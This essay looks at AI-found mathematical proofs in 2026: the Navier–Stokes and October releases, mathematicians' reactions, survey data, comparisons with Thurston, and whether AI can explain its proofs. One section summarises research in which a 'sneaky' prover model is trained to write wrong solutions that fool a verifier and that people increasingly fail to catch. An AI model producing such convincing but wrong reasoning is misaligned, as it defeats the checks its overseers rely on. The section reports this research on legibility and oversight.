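The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treated as a continuous substance rather than a collection of molecules. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters to predict the weather. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the equations have solutions in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts out smooth has to stay smooth or could develop a singularity, where the speed of the fluid grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute included this question, along with the Poincaré conjecture, among its seven Millennium Prize Problems, worth a million dollars each.

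OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) outlines the solution. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth outside force acts on it. A vortex spirals inwards and stretches into a thin thread, speeding up as it shrinks, while its energy stays finite. An infinitely strong force would also break the equations, but that would not count, so the breakdown has to come from the fluid's own motion. The terms for acceleration, pressure, momentum and viscosity must become enormous and still cancel so precisely that the force left over is smooth.

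The official problem offers four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one of them settles it. Under A and B, flows always stay smooth when no outside force acts. Under C and D, a flow can break down, and an outside force is allowed. OpenAI's system proved C and D, which leaves open whether a flow can break down without an outside force.

OpenAI started on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems. It ran many copies, or agents, of an unreleased model in groups whose members could exchange messages. People at the company gave the groups different versions of the question. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the company moved others to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. It also passed useful ideas from one group to another. The successful group, of about 10,000 agents, reached a proof 88 hours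 after the first agents started. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the computing would cost roughly six to ten million dollars at the price of OpenAI's most advanced public model.

### Which pages can a reader skip?

The proof runs to 166 pages, and a machine-checked version persuaded most mathematicians that it was correct. In an NPR report two weeks after the release, James Maynard of Oxford said that it had so far been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called it "a terribly written paper". Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that "the paper is not written for humans". He could not tell from it which parts were important, which were routine, or how the ideas fed into one another.

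Buckmaster had reason to be annoyed, because he and Levent Alpöge, who works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had been getting close to solving the same problem. He suspects that OpenAI knew more about their approach than it said, which OpenAI denies. Maynard had signed a protest by 25 Fields medallists. Gómez-Serrano is probably the best witness of the three, because he uses AI in his own research and thinks that this proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

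Readers of the Navier–Stokes paper have the steps but must find the ideas among them. Thurston's foliation papers had the opposite fault, because they left so much out. An expert can usually skip most of a paper in her own subfield, just as someone who knows toasters can skip most of the manual in Thurston's analogy. But in September the experts did not know which of the 166 pages they could skip.

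Readers got little from the proof even though they already had much of the background. Mathematicians had studied fluid equations for decades, and Martin Hairer, of the Swiss university EPFL, told NPR that everyone expected this to be the next Millennium Problem to be solved. Missing background therefore explains the difficulty here less well than it explained the trouble with foliations.

Haste explains more. Buckmaster said that OpenAI's announcement had forced him to publish his own preliminary results too early. They too relied heavily on AI, and he admitted that they were not very well written, though the introduction at least contained the key ideas. OpenAI might have produced a better paper with a few more weeks. Readers had also had only two weeks to study it, whereas the Orsay experts needed a course and a series of lectures to learn Thurston's proofs.

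Even with more time, outsiders may not be able to recover what an AI proof leaves out. Thurston still remembered what his papers left out, and he could give the Orsay seminar a hint when it got stuck. The Navier–Stokes agents exchanged 2.7 million messages on the way to their proof. Reading one every ten seconds, day and night, would take about ten months. Outsiders can't simply question the prover either, because, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out, the agents ran on a model that the public cannot use.

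Something similar already happens with less famous papers. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) includes an anonymous account by a young mathematician whose project depended on a paper written entirely by AI. The mathematician could not understand even the main theorem, none of the paper's human authors could explain it much better, and the project had stalled for several weeks. Another respondent compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks that you can cross, trusting every plank, without knowing why it had to stand there. In the past, this respondent added, you could usually find somebody who had walked through the valley.

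### 722 papers in an evening

OpenAI sorted the October papers into 372 families of results. Hindustan Times reported the next day that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviews the company's claims. OpenAI says that it fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%, which makes about 234 full solutions, 100 partial ones and 37 that are neither. On these figures, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

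The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis says that they all lie on its centre line. Until October, mathematicians could exclude them only from a sliver at the edge that gets narrower the higher you go. The new 199-page paper excludes them from an eighth of the strip on each side, which is still well short of the Riemann hypothesis. Infobae's *'Impresionante', 'devastador'* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times report, says that none of the October papers fully solves a Millennium Prize Problem.

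The typical result took about as much computing as three hours of ordinary use of ChatGPT's most expensive version. Leech and colleagues very roughly put the cost at between 100 and 1,000 dollars. The zeta result probably took much more computing.

Some of these papers will be hard to absorb for reasons familiar to students of foliations in 1974. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results. For the others, readers have only the finished proof. Several papers also rely on other new ones. In one, the model proves that no procedure can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The 62-page paper uses two other results from the same release that nobody had yet confirmed. Thurston's 1974 announcement also relied on unpublished papers.

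Number theorists nevertheless began to make sense of the zeta paper within days. On 8 October Frank Calegari posted a digest of several of the new results, in which he called the zeta result a very strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without the full Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues found a follow-up paper from outside the release. They could also identify the zeta paper's main contribution, which was to make two existing methods of comparison compatible, because the paper describes it. Gómez-Serrano had looked for that kind of guidance in the Navier–Stokes paper and not found it. Between the two releases, a group of mathematicians gave OpenAI recommendations on how to publish AI results, and OpenAI says it drew on them. So the first of Thurston's effects may depend a good deal on how a company presents a proof, though the most famous result of the day would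 have found readers sooner than the other 700 papers anyway.

### "They have annihilated my field of research"

The October release was worst for people who had spent years on one of the solved problems. Steven Boykey Sidley collected their reactions in a column for Daily Maverick, many of them from a blog called Proofs and Prompts. Sidley expects the new proofs to wreck thousands of careers, and chose mostly bleak examples. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, wrote that every major open problem he had ever mentioned in a lecture, paper or grant proposal had been solved overnight. "They have annihilated my field of research," he told the journalist Derek Thompson. Matt Zaremsky had spent four years on the Boone–Higman conjecture, in a group that made about one breakthrough a year. He said it was as if they had been slowly uncovering a dinosaur skeleton when a company arrived,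 dynamited the site, handed them the bones and drove off. Alain Valette said that the questions behind 46 years of his career were gone.

Younger people also had practical losses. Tasmin Chu had to rewrite a grant proposal due the following week. Tristan Humbert, who was applying for postdoctoral jobs, spent the morning redrafting a research plan that had just become obsolete. Both cases fit Thurston's explanation about theorem credit. A young mathematician has to persuade a committee that she has good problems and a fair chance of solving them first, and the release left her with fewer such problems.

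That explanation fits the older mathematicians less well. A Fields medallist has all the credit he could need, and someone with 46 years of work behind him probably does too. They seem to miss the search itself. Chu similarly said she grieved for the years of quiet thinking she had expected to spend on her problem, not for the answer. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, said that one cannot unhear a spoiler.

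Thurston's theorems must have been spoilers too, for Lawson and the others who had been constructing foliations on one family of manifolds at a time. Lawson expressed admiration in a note added to a published survey article, but a mathematician who was upset would be unlikely to say so there.

### The 70 per cent

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, all at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed a larger group. Between 17 September and 8 October, 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions filled in their online form. About 85% were graduate students. Of the 266 who answered a question about their future, 69.9% said that over the last couple of months they had become less likely to continue in academic mathematics. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge gives rounded figures for several other answers.

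| Question | More pessimistic answer | More optimistic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a tenure-track job | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

The 70% is easy to overinterpret. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check. They spread the form through colleagues, department mailing lists and group chats, and people who worry about AI were probably more likely to fill it in. The figure includes everyone whose chance of staying had fallen, whether from 90% to 85% or from 90% to 10%. It is also based on what people expect to do, and a student who feels discouraged in September may still take a job in mathematics three years later.

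Almost all the answers came in before 6 October, so few respondents can have been reacting to the 722 papers. They had seen a series of AI results since May, including the Navier–Stokes proof, and were thinking about what might come next. The warnings about Thurston were also about what he was likely to prove next. Otherwise, the evidence from the two periods is complementary. We know that the Orsay group broke up, but nobody surveyed its members while they were deciding to leave. The young mathematicians of 2026 have given their reasons, but it will take years to count how many leave.

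Some of those reasons explain how losing the chance of credit could lead mathematicians to leave the field, a step that Thurston left out. One respondent says that it feels risky to work on any publicly known conjecture, because an AI system might solve it after two months of effort. This has put the respondent off at least two projects. Another thinks that partial results can no longer be published, because somebody may soon publish a full solution. A third would no longer mention open problems or future directions in a paper. Established researchers felt the same pressure. According to Hindustan Times, when rumours of the October release spread, mathematicians rushed to publish their own AI-assisted work before OpenAI could beat them to it.

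Credit alone does not satisfy everyone either. One respondent had published a couple of papers that were essentially write-ups of proofs an AI system had found. The respondent wrote that the results were nice and the papers looked good on a CV, but added, "I am not proud of them".

The fear of losing a problem has also made some people secretive. One respondent loves talking about unfinished work but is now afraid to. Another describes a visiting student who heard a research group present work in progress, then sent its leader an AI-generated proof of one of the problems. If such conversations stop, mathematicians will also lose a way of learning from each other, which is how people such as Fathi and Levitt learned some of Thurston's mathematics.

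The respondents also had worries unrelated to being first. Aaj Tak's Hindi report *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?* adds that 69% feared research funding would move from universities to private AI companies, and 59% wondered whether mathematics would still be a rewarding career in ten years. A few wrote that they cared more about whether AI would kill everyone. Theorem credit therefore accounts for only some of the 70%, and the published answers don't show how much.

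### Those who were glad

For Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a reporter talked to more than 20 mathematicians at a congress in Philadelphia in July and was surprised by how many felt optimistic about their own work. A fair number had found AI helpful in limited ways and seemed to expect it to keep complementing people. But Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal and was about to join OpenAI's safety team, expected AI to surpass professional mathematicians very soon. The October release fits his forecast better than the expectation that AI would keep complementing people.

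Yet the mathematics in that release delighted many people. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, said that until very recently it was unimaginable that the frontiers of the subject could move so far in a day. Alex Kontorovich, of Rutgers University, wrote that a human who proved the zeta result would get an instant Fields Medal. The newsletter thezvi (2026) quotes other specialists who went straight to the results in their own areas. Isaac Kim listed five in quantum physics and computing and said there were too many to mention. Steven Strogatz, of Cornell, was amazed by one about multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The number of steps needed grows as a power of the table's size, and the result lowered the best known exponent from about 2.37 to 2.25. He compared this to Bob Beamon's 1968 long jump, which beat the world record by more than half a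 metre.

Strogatz was heartbroken as well as thrilled, and according to Sidley he broke down in several interviews. He told a podcast that mathematicians were losing the chance to be the hero who solves a problem and explains it to the world. But he took comfort from a colleague who had compared the new models to a telescope, since somebody still has to decide where to point it.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, of the University of Texas at Austin, had a personal reason to dislike what he called the Mathocalypse. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are too hard for computers to solve even approximately. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her, and their nine-year-old son teased her that a robot had solved it first. Aaronson still called it one of the biggest days in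 mathematical history, whatever anyone felt about it, and he had no patience with people who would dismiss the proofs as slop. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that he compared the change to spending a lifetime learning to survive in a rainforest, then discovering a huge resort next door, with a helipad and heated pools. Most people would be glad to find the resort, but their survival skills would be much less useful.

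Ken Ono, of the University of Virginia, told the New York Times that the release had felt like a punch in the stomach, but that excitement and determination were quickly taking over. He is also the founding mathematician of the AI company Axiom Math, so he has an interest in the outcome. Ono expects the zeta result to have an encyclopaedia's worth of consequences. If he is right, it could give number theorists a great deal of new work, as the geometrization conjecture did for topologists.

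Some of the young mathematicians in the survey were pleased too. One, who had never seen advancing the frontier as the main point, wrote, "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." The young Thurston assumed all mathematicians felt this way. Another can now prove in an hour a lemma that would once have taken days, and uses the time saved to organise ideas. A third hopes that AI will end the pressure to publish quickly and that universities will come to value teaching and clear explanation more, which is much the same as what Thurston asked for in 1994.

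### Nowhere that Thurston isn't

A student in 1975 only had to avoid Thurston's interests, and the Orsay group could move from foliations to surfaces and hyperbolic geometry. Mathematicians in 2026 have no obvious field to move to, because the October papers answer important questions in almost every branch of mathematics, including algebra, number theory, logic and topology. More than 3,600 of the problems the model tried led to no published result, but a student cannot tell which of those are safe to work on. OpenAI used little computing power on a typical result, and its next model may succeed where this one failed. Survey respondents who are looking for alternatives mention applied mathematics, AI safety and problems they invent themselves.

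The group at Lille kept going through the 1970s by working on a good question that Thurston had not answered. That may be harder now. Thurston could work on only a few things at once and had no reason to take up every small problem that interested the group, but today anyone with an AI subscription can try one, as the visiting student did. One respondent who does not use AI can think of no safe problems except those that have never appeared in print, and still fears that somebody will feed them to a model.

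New questions may not draw people in as they did before, either. Thurston's open questions and unpublished theorems about three-dimensional manifolds left work for other mathematicians. Four other papers in the October release already use the zeta result, so the model had begun to work out the consequences of its theorem before anybody outside OpenAI had seen it.

Thurston also stopped working on foliations, and he chose to publish less in his next subject. Foliation theory then had a quiet decade or two in which Gabai, Calegari and others could find new questions without Thurston answering them first. Shortly before the October release, the mathematicians who advise OpenAI asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that only the companies can use. OpenAI answered that it was important to continue. On 26 October it claimed a further result, about the theory of the strong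 nuclear force, according to the blog post *First Concrete Evidence for String Theory*. A field may not get a similar quiet period while the prover is still working on it.

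## Can a stronger prover pass on understanding as well as proofs?

When Thurston turned to three-dimensional manifolds, he held back proofs and taught people how he thought. An AI company could keep publishing proofs and still teach as he did, if its systems can teach. How much this would help depends on why people find a particular proof unreadable.

### Why can't anyone read it?

Some proofs are hard to follow just because they are badly written, even though specialists already have words for the ideas. Stan Letovsky's *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026) describes one way this can happen, in which an AI system never introduces the definition that would let it state a recurring argument once. A ten-line argument that occurs thirty times fills 300 lines, but stating it once as a lemma and citing it in one line each time takes only 40. Anyone who knows the subject and writes well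 can repair such a proof.

Other proofs need concepts that no reader knows yet. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, explained this to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel using Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The statement is simple, but the known proof connects two "mountains" of ideas, one about elliptic curves and one about modular forms. Mathematicians had to develop both before anyone could ask about the link between them. If an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis introduced another such body of ideas, people would need courses, examples and time to play with the new objects, because editing would not make the proof readable. The expansion factor would start high for everyone.

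There may also be proofs with no short explanation. Appel and Haken's computer proof of the four-colour theorem could be one. You can understand why checking a finite list of pieces of maps is enough, but each piece may pass the check for its own reasons, with no explanation that covers them all. The best anyone can do with such a proof is to explain why the list is complete, let a machine check it, and keep looking for a different proof.

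These proofs all look alike at first, because an expert reads for a week and gives up. An idea from Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who runs a group on automatic theorem proving at Cambridge, could help tell them apart. In Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), he proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints from which an expert could rebuild it. If the hints take k bits and the rebuilding takes time t, the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t. The 2ᵏ term counts the possible sets of hints, since an expert who had none could try them all. Ten bits allow 1,024 sets.

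Gowers wanted to know how hard a proof is to find, but hints can also show how hard it has to be to read. Suppose someone who has worked through a proof writes the shortest hints that would let a colleague rebuild it. If a page in the subject's ordinary vocabulary is enough, the original was badly written. If the page has to begin by defining new objects, and those objects also shorten other proofs, the subject needed new concepts. If the hints are almost as long as the proof, there may be no short explanation. Nobody can be certain, since a simpler proof may turn up decades later, as Meigniez's did for Thurston's codimension-one theorem.

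### Points one unit apart

Readers had little trouble with one AI proof of 2026, and within weeks they were using its method elsewhere. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. You can get more from the same grid by choosing a different distance as the unit. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², the circle of radius √65 around a grid point passes through 16 others. If you shrink a large grid until √65 becomes 1, you have about 8n pairs.

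Erdős used numbers that are sums of two squares in more and more ways, so his count grew slightly faster than any fixed multiple of n. He conjectured that nobody could do much better. If he was right, no large set of n points could have as many as n^1.01 such pairs, for example. He eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The points of a square grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with the integers of more complicated number systems, called number fields. Each integer in one of these fields has f versions, which can be plotted one per plane in f planes. Together, the integers form a lattice in the higher-dimensional space that combines these planes.

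1. Collect the lattice points that lie within a fixed distance of the centre in every plane.
2. Find many "unit steps" in the lattice, which are numbers whose length is exactly one in every plane. Adding a unit step to a lattice point gives another lattice point close by.
3. Throw away all the planes but one. The points stay separate, and each step now joins two points of that plane that are exactly one unit apart.
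4. Repeat with more and more planes. Each extra plane multiplies both the number of points and the number of steps.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that each plane multiplied the number of points by 1,000 and the number of steps by 2. Then f planes would give n = 1,000^f points, each with about 2^f partners. Since 2 is about 1,000^0.1, the set would have roughly n^1.1 pairs, far more than Erdős thought possible.

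The steps come from a counting argument. In a suitable field there are (k + 1)^f ways to combine certain primes, but these fall into only h classes, so some class contains at least (k + 1)^f / h of them. Comparing the combinations in that class gives a supply of numbers, and dividing each by its mirror image gives a unit step. The lattice must also stay dense as f grows, and number theorists had known since the 1960s how to build infinite towers of fields that keep it dense.

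### From one conjecture to the next

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, which nine mathematicians wrote and OpenAI released with the announcement, simplifies the model's proof. The original proof used many different primes once each, which required a delicate balance between the number of primes and the density of the lattice. After reading it, Will Sawin saw that a single prime, used many times, was enough, and the worked example uses 101. The complete argument now takes a few pages and assumes a semester or two of graduate algebraic number theory. Victor Wang, another of the nine, wrote that the proof's short length had made it fairly smooth to check, and that people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer version.

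Accounts differ on how readable the AI's paper was. Arul Shankar, also one of the nine, called it "quite well written up", but *But Dumbo could already fly?*, an article in the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, says people had to rewrite the proof to make it clear. A footnote by Alon and colleagues may explain the difference. It says the model produced the mathematics in one go, and people then worked with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to improve the exposition. Shankar was therefore praising a text that people had already helped to edit.

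According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, people took just one week to adapt the technique and disprove another major conjecture, the sum-product conjecture. It is about how many different sums and products you can make from pairs of numbers in a set. The set 1, 2, 3, …, 10 has only 19 different sums but 42 different products. The set 1, 2, 4, …, 512 also has ten members, but has 55 different sums and only 19 different products. The conjecture was that for a large set of n numbers, at least one of the two counts must grow almost as fast as n².

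Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, constructed sets of real numbers for which both counts stay below n^(2−c), where c is a fixed positive number that they roughly estimate at 0.00000087. The conjecture may still hold for whole numbers, the case that interested Erdős most. The unit-distance result had inspired them to try number fields with many planes, but their proof needed much less number theory than the AI's. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board and came up with almost all the ideas themselves.

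The week is a little misleading, because Thomas Bloom and Sawin were among the nine who had studied the unit-distance proof before its release. Bloom had also thought about the sum-product problem for some time. Smithsonian Magazine quotes him as saying that once you know something might be possible, "you're willing to try a bit harder". So he benefited from both the news and the method. Such news can help AI systems a lot too. The mathematician Xiao Ma got the public ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to find the unit-distance counterexample after telling it that a disproof existed and asking it to develop one of its own ideas.

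The disproof also drew in other mathematicians. A week after the announcement, Senger (2026) published *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, which he had mostly worked on between 2015 and 2021 before getting stuck, because the disproof had caused "an upsurge in interest in the problem". *More sum-product type counterexamples* (2026) followed in June. Thurston, by contrast, remembered mathematicians leaving the field of foliations.

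### Why this one was easy

By Gowers's measure, the unit-distance proof probably needs fairly few hints because so many of the ideas were already in print, though he admits that he is speculating. One hint is "Look for a counterexample", which gives only one bit of information but is valuable because almost everybody believed the conjecture. Another would point towards generalising the square grid. When Gowers asked Sawin what would help next, Sawin suggested trying number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small.

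The concepts therefore already existed but were unfamiliar to people who worked on arrangements of points. Melanie Matchett Wood, a number theorist, believes that the same group would have found the counterexample themselves if someone had assembled them a month earlier and given them a similar amount of time to look for one. The group included both combinatorialists and number theorists, so somebody could explain each part to the others. Wood also complained that the AI's paper did not properly cite earlier work with related ideas. The nine added those references, which give a newcomer somewhere to start.

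OpenAI also published a rewritten summary of the reasoning that led the model to the proof. In it, the model tries one construction after another before it writes, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Shankar could point to the paragraph where the decisive idea appears. Readers did not see the original output, but the summary gave them some of the reflection that Thurston had left out of his foliation papers.

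The result also left work for others. Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014, while the best upper bound, from 1984, is 4/3. Anyone can try to narrow that gap and earn credit for it, whereas Thurston's existence theorems for foliations left no such gap to work on.

Still, the proof may have been easy to absorb partly because less of it was new. Bloom asked whether mathematicians now understood the geometry of point sets better, and answered with "a moderated yes". The counterexample shows that number theory bears on such questions more than anyone suspected, but it introduces no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed. The case is good evidence that people can absorb an AI proof built from known concepts, but little evidence about whether they could absorb one that introduces its own.

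### Forty-five seconds per solution

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used grade-school mathematics to test whether a stronger system can learn to write clearly. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers. Its scores rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily trained model's solutions as on those of a less trained one.

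To fix this, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier, trained with about a thousandth of the compute. They repeated the following steps for several rounds.

1. Train the verifier to predict which solutions are correct.
2. Train the prover in two roles. When told to be helpful, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. When told to be sneaky, it earns one for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
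3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, so that the same tricks will not work again.

By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they had judged the model's solutions before the training began. But the helpful prover's accuracy improved only half as much as that of a model trained for right answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

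The gap in compute between prover and verifier also mattered. Training went similarly with verifiers that had from about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. Solutions were also hard to read when the verifier was as large as the prover, perhaps because the prover could predict the verifier's mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that different settings would have fixed both problems. If the pattern is real, the best reader for an AI system to practice on would be much weaker than the system but still able to follow some of its work.

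Some of the legibility tax may be avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues suggested training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite the solutions. Kim and Lee develop this idea in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026). They train a solver only for correctness, then train a separate translator to rewrite its solutions so that a weaker system can check them, without changing the answers. The unit-distance group did this kind of rewriting by hand.

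All of this concerns checking, which is only a small part of absorbing a proof. A person can see in 45 seconds that a sum about somebody's age is right and learn nothing from it. The training also needed problems with known answers, which open research problems don't have. And a clear explanation can still be wrong. The sneaky prover's wrong solutions became harder for people to catch as training went on, although Kirchner and colleagues say that this part of the human testing had design flaws.

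### Four grandmasters

A study of chess came closer to testing whether a machine can teach. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess only by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in PNAS in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people did not already have, then tried to teach them to four leading grandmasters.

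They treated a concept as a direction in the space of numbers that AlphaZero computes from a position. To find one, they compared lines of play and searched for the simplest direction that separated a plan AlphaZero chose from the alternatives. Most candidates were of no use for teaching, so they kept only those that were novel and teachable. A concept counted as novel if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. It counted as teachable if a second AI program, which did not know the concept, could learn it and use it to choose better moves.

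Schut and colleagues then turned the concepts that passed into chess puzzles. In one, most players would continue their attack on the king's side by capturing a pawn with the rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first row to regroup on the other side of the board. The grandmasters tried these puzzles, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then took another test. All four found more of its moves than before, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans.

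Schut and colleagues relied on the players to work out the concepts from examples, without verbal explanation, much as Thurston expected readers of his notes to build up pictures for themselves. This suggests that a stronger system can pass on an unfamiliar idea without being able to write well about it, provided the students are already experts.

The evidence is thin, however. The four participants were compared only with their own earlier attempts, so practice could explain some of the gain. The study had also filtered out concepts that another program could not learn, so its success does not show how much of what AlphaZero learned can be taught. Finally, a chess player can win by copying a good move without knowing why it works, but a mathematician who wants to extend a proof has to understand it.

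### Who should do the explaining?

Letovsky's account gives a reason to expect AI systems to become good at exposition. He suggests that shorter proofs are easier to understand, if their length doesn't include the shared library of definitions and theorems they use. If so, a machine could repeatedly rewrite a proof, keep the changes that shorten it, and propose new definitions along the way. Gowers also guesses that AI will soon be good at formulating definitions and building theories.

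Bloom and colleagues' paper contains a small example. They needed to know that certain numbers called units cannot all be close to 1, and had planned to cite a complicated theorem. GPT-5.5 Pro suggested a direct argument that a reader can follow without looking anything up. Suppose all versions of a unit u have size between 0.62 and 1.61. Then each version of u² + 1/u² − 2 is at least 0 and less than 1. If this number is not zero, the product of its versions is strictly between 0 and 1, but for numbers of this kind the product must be a whole number. So u² + 1/u² − 2 is zero, and u is 1 or −1.

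But a short proof can still be hard to understand if the reader doesn't know the library of results it relies on. Thurston's four-page paper of 1972 was hard because he left so much out. Letovsky acknowledges that size may not be the only criterion. A good expositor also has to guess what a particular reader already knows and where that reader will go wrong. Sanderson doubts that AI can do this yet. One chapter of his interview is titled "Good writing requires theory of mind that AI still lacks", and according to another, learning will still depend on human curation. The Navier–Stokes paper supports his view, since experts found it so hard to read.

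Terence Tao expects explanation to become a larger part of mathematicians' work. According to The Decoder, he told the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that proofs could go from scarce to overwhelming in number, and that people would have to decide which results matter and how to present them. The mathematician Kirwin Hampshire, in his July essay "The Dark Night of Mathematics", finds no comfort in the idea that mathematicians can still judge, present and appreciate proofs found by machines. For him, searching for new mathematics is a spiritual experience that explaining someone else's discovery does not replace. Even if many mathematicians feel as Hampshire does, Tao could still be right that the subject will need them to spend more of their time on explanation.

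The evidence suggests that AI can already help with badly written proofs, at least when an expert works with it. For proofs that need new concepts, the chess study is encouraging, but it involved only four players and a set of puzzles, which is much less than teaching a theory that takes a graduate student two years to learn.

### Is following the same as understanding?

Even a perfect explanation might give the reader less than working on the problem would. Harriss and Stange write that the value of a proof or a picture lies as much in the engagement it produces as in the thing itself. They describe how Gaspard Monge, who designed the original curriculum of the École Polytechnique, made his students learn geometry by drawing models. He expected them to gain exact knowledge by training the hand along with the mind, and they could not have done that by looking at somebody else's drawing.

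Jacob Tsimerman's remarks on the unit-distance proof support this. He had once looked for a counterexample using number fields of fixed degree. He had thought of increasing the degree but found the idea "very scary" and knew that such attempts often fail. He could therefore list the choices that make the construction hard to find, such as how large the primes and the ball of points should be. He warned that it is always tempting to read a finished proof and call it obvious. Someone who had only followed the proof would be more likely to call it obvious, and would know less about what to try when the next problem needs different choices.

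But other members of the group seem to have understood the solution without having worked on the problem. Shankar and Wood had never heard of the problem before they saw the solution, and Daniel Litt, who had little experience with it, was soon thinking about improvements and variants. All three had spent years working on the number theory involved. Similarly, Bloom could apply the new method to sums and products because he had already struggled with that question. So a person may not need to have worked on a problem to understand its solution, but probably does need to have worked on something close to it.

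Gowers therefore worries about what happens if fewer people spend years developing deep expertise. He fears that within a decade or two the literature could expand enormously, with no human community left that understands it. Better explanations would not prevent this if they only help people who have learned by struggling with problems themselves.

An experiment could help settle the question. One group of graduate students would attempt a problem for two weeks and then study a good explanation of the solution for two weeks, while another group would spend all four weeks with the explanation and an AI tutor. Both groups would then try to adapt the method to a new problem. If the second group did as well, much of the worry about mathematicians no longer searching for proofs themselves would be about enjoyment and careers rather than understanding.

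### Ninety-three years of reading

The October release of 372 families of results shows how much good exposition could save. As an illustration with assumed numbers, suppose that a result counts as absorbed once three people have understood it properly, and that each needs four weeks. Then the total is

372 × 3 × 4 = 4,464 reader-weeks,

or 93 working years of 48 weeks. If good exposition cuts the four weeks to one, the total falls to 1,116 reader-weeks, or a little over 23 years. The table adds two less favourable cases.

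| Assumption | Reader-weeks | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks per reader | 4,464 | 93 |
| Good exposition cuts this to one week | 1,116 | 23.25 |
| The same, but writing each exposition takes a person four weeks | 2,604 | 54.25 |
| Exposition shortens the reading for only two thirds of the results | 2,232 | 46.5 |

A good exposition saves three readers nine weeks of reading in total, so it is worth writing if it takes less than nine weeks. For ten readers, it saves thirty weeks. If an AI system produced the explanation in an hour, nearly all that time would still be saved, as long as nobody had to spend weeks checking it. The last row of the table allows for results that need new concepts or have no short explanation. If several results needed the same new concept, people would have to learn it only once, and the total would fall again.

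A large community could do ninety-three years of work. It would take 1,116 people four weeks each, and more than 3,000 mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, a 2026 statement on how their subject should use AI. But the readers would have to know the right subjects and finish before the next release. If a release of this size came every three months, 372 people would have to read full time to keep up, or 93 if every result came with a good exposition.

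## Would slower release or a different system of credit help?

Better explanations would copy only half of Thurston's approach to three-dimensional manifolds, because he also held back theorems so that others could find them. Holding back is more awkward for an AI developer, which can do it at several points. It can leave a problem alone, solve it and tell nobody, or announce a solution and withhold the proof. The last option spoils the problem for everyone else and gives them nothing to learn from. Leading mathematicians spent much of the autumn of 2026 asking AI companies to think harder about why they were attacking famous problems, and in October OpenAI announced a proof without releasing it.

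### "Severely misaligned"

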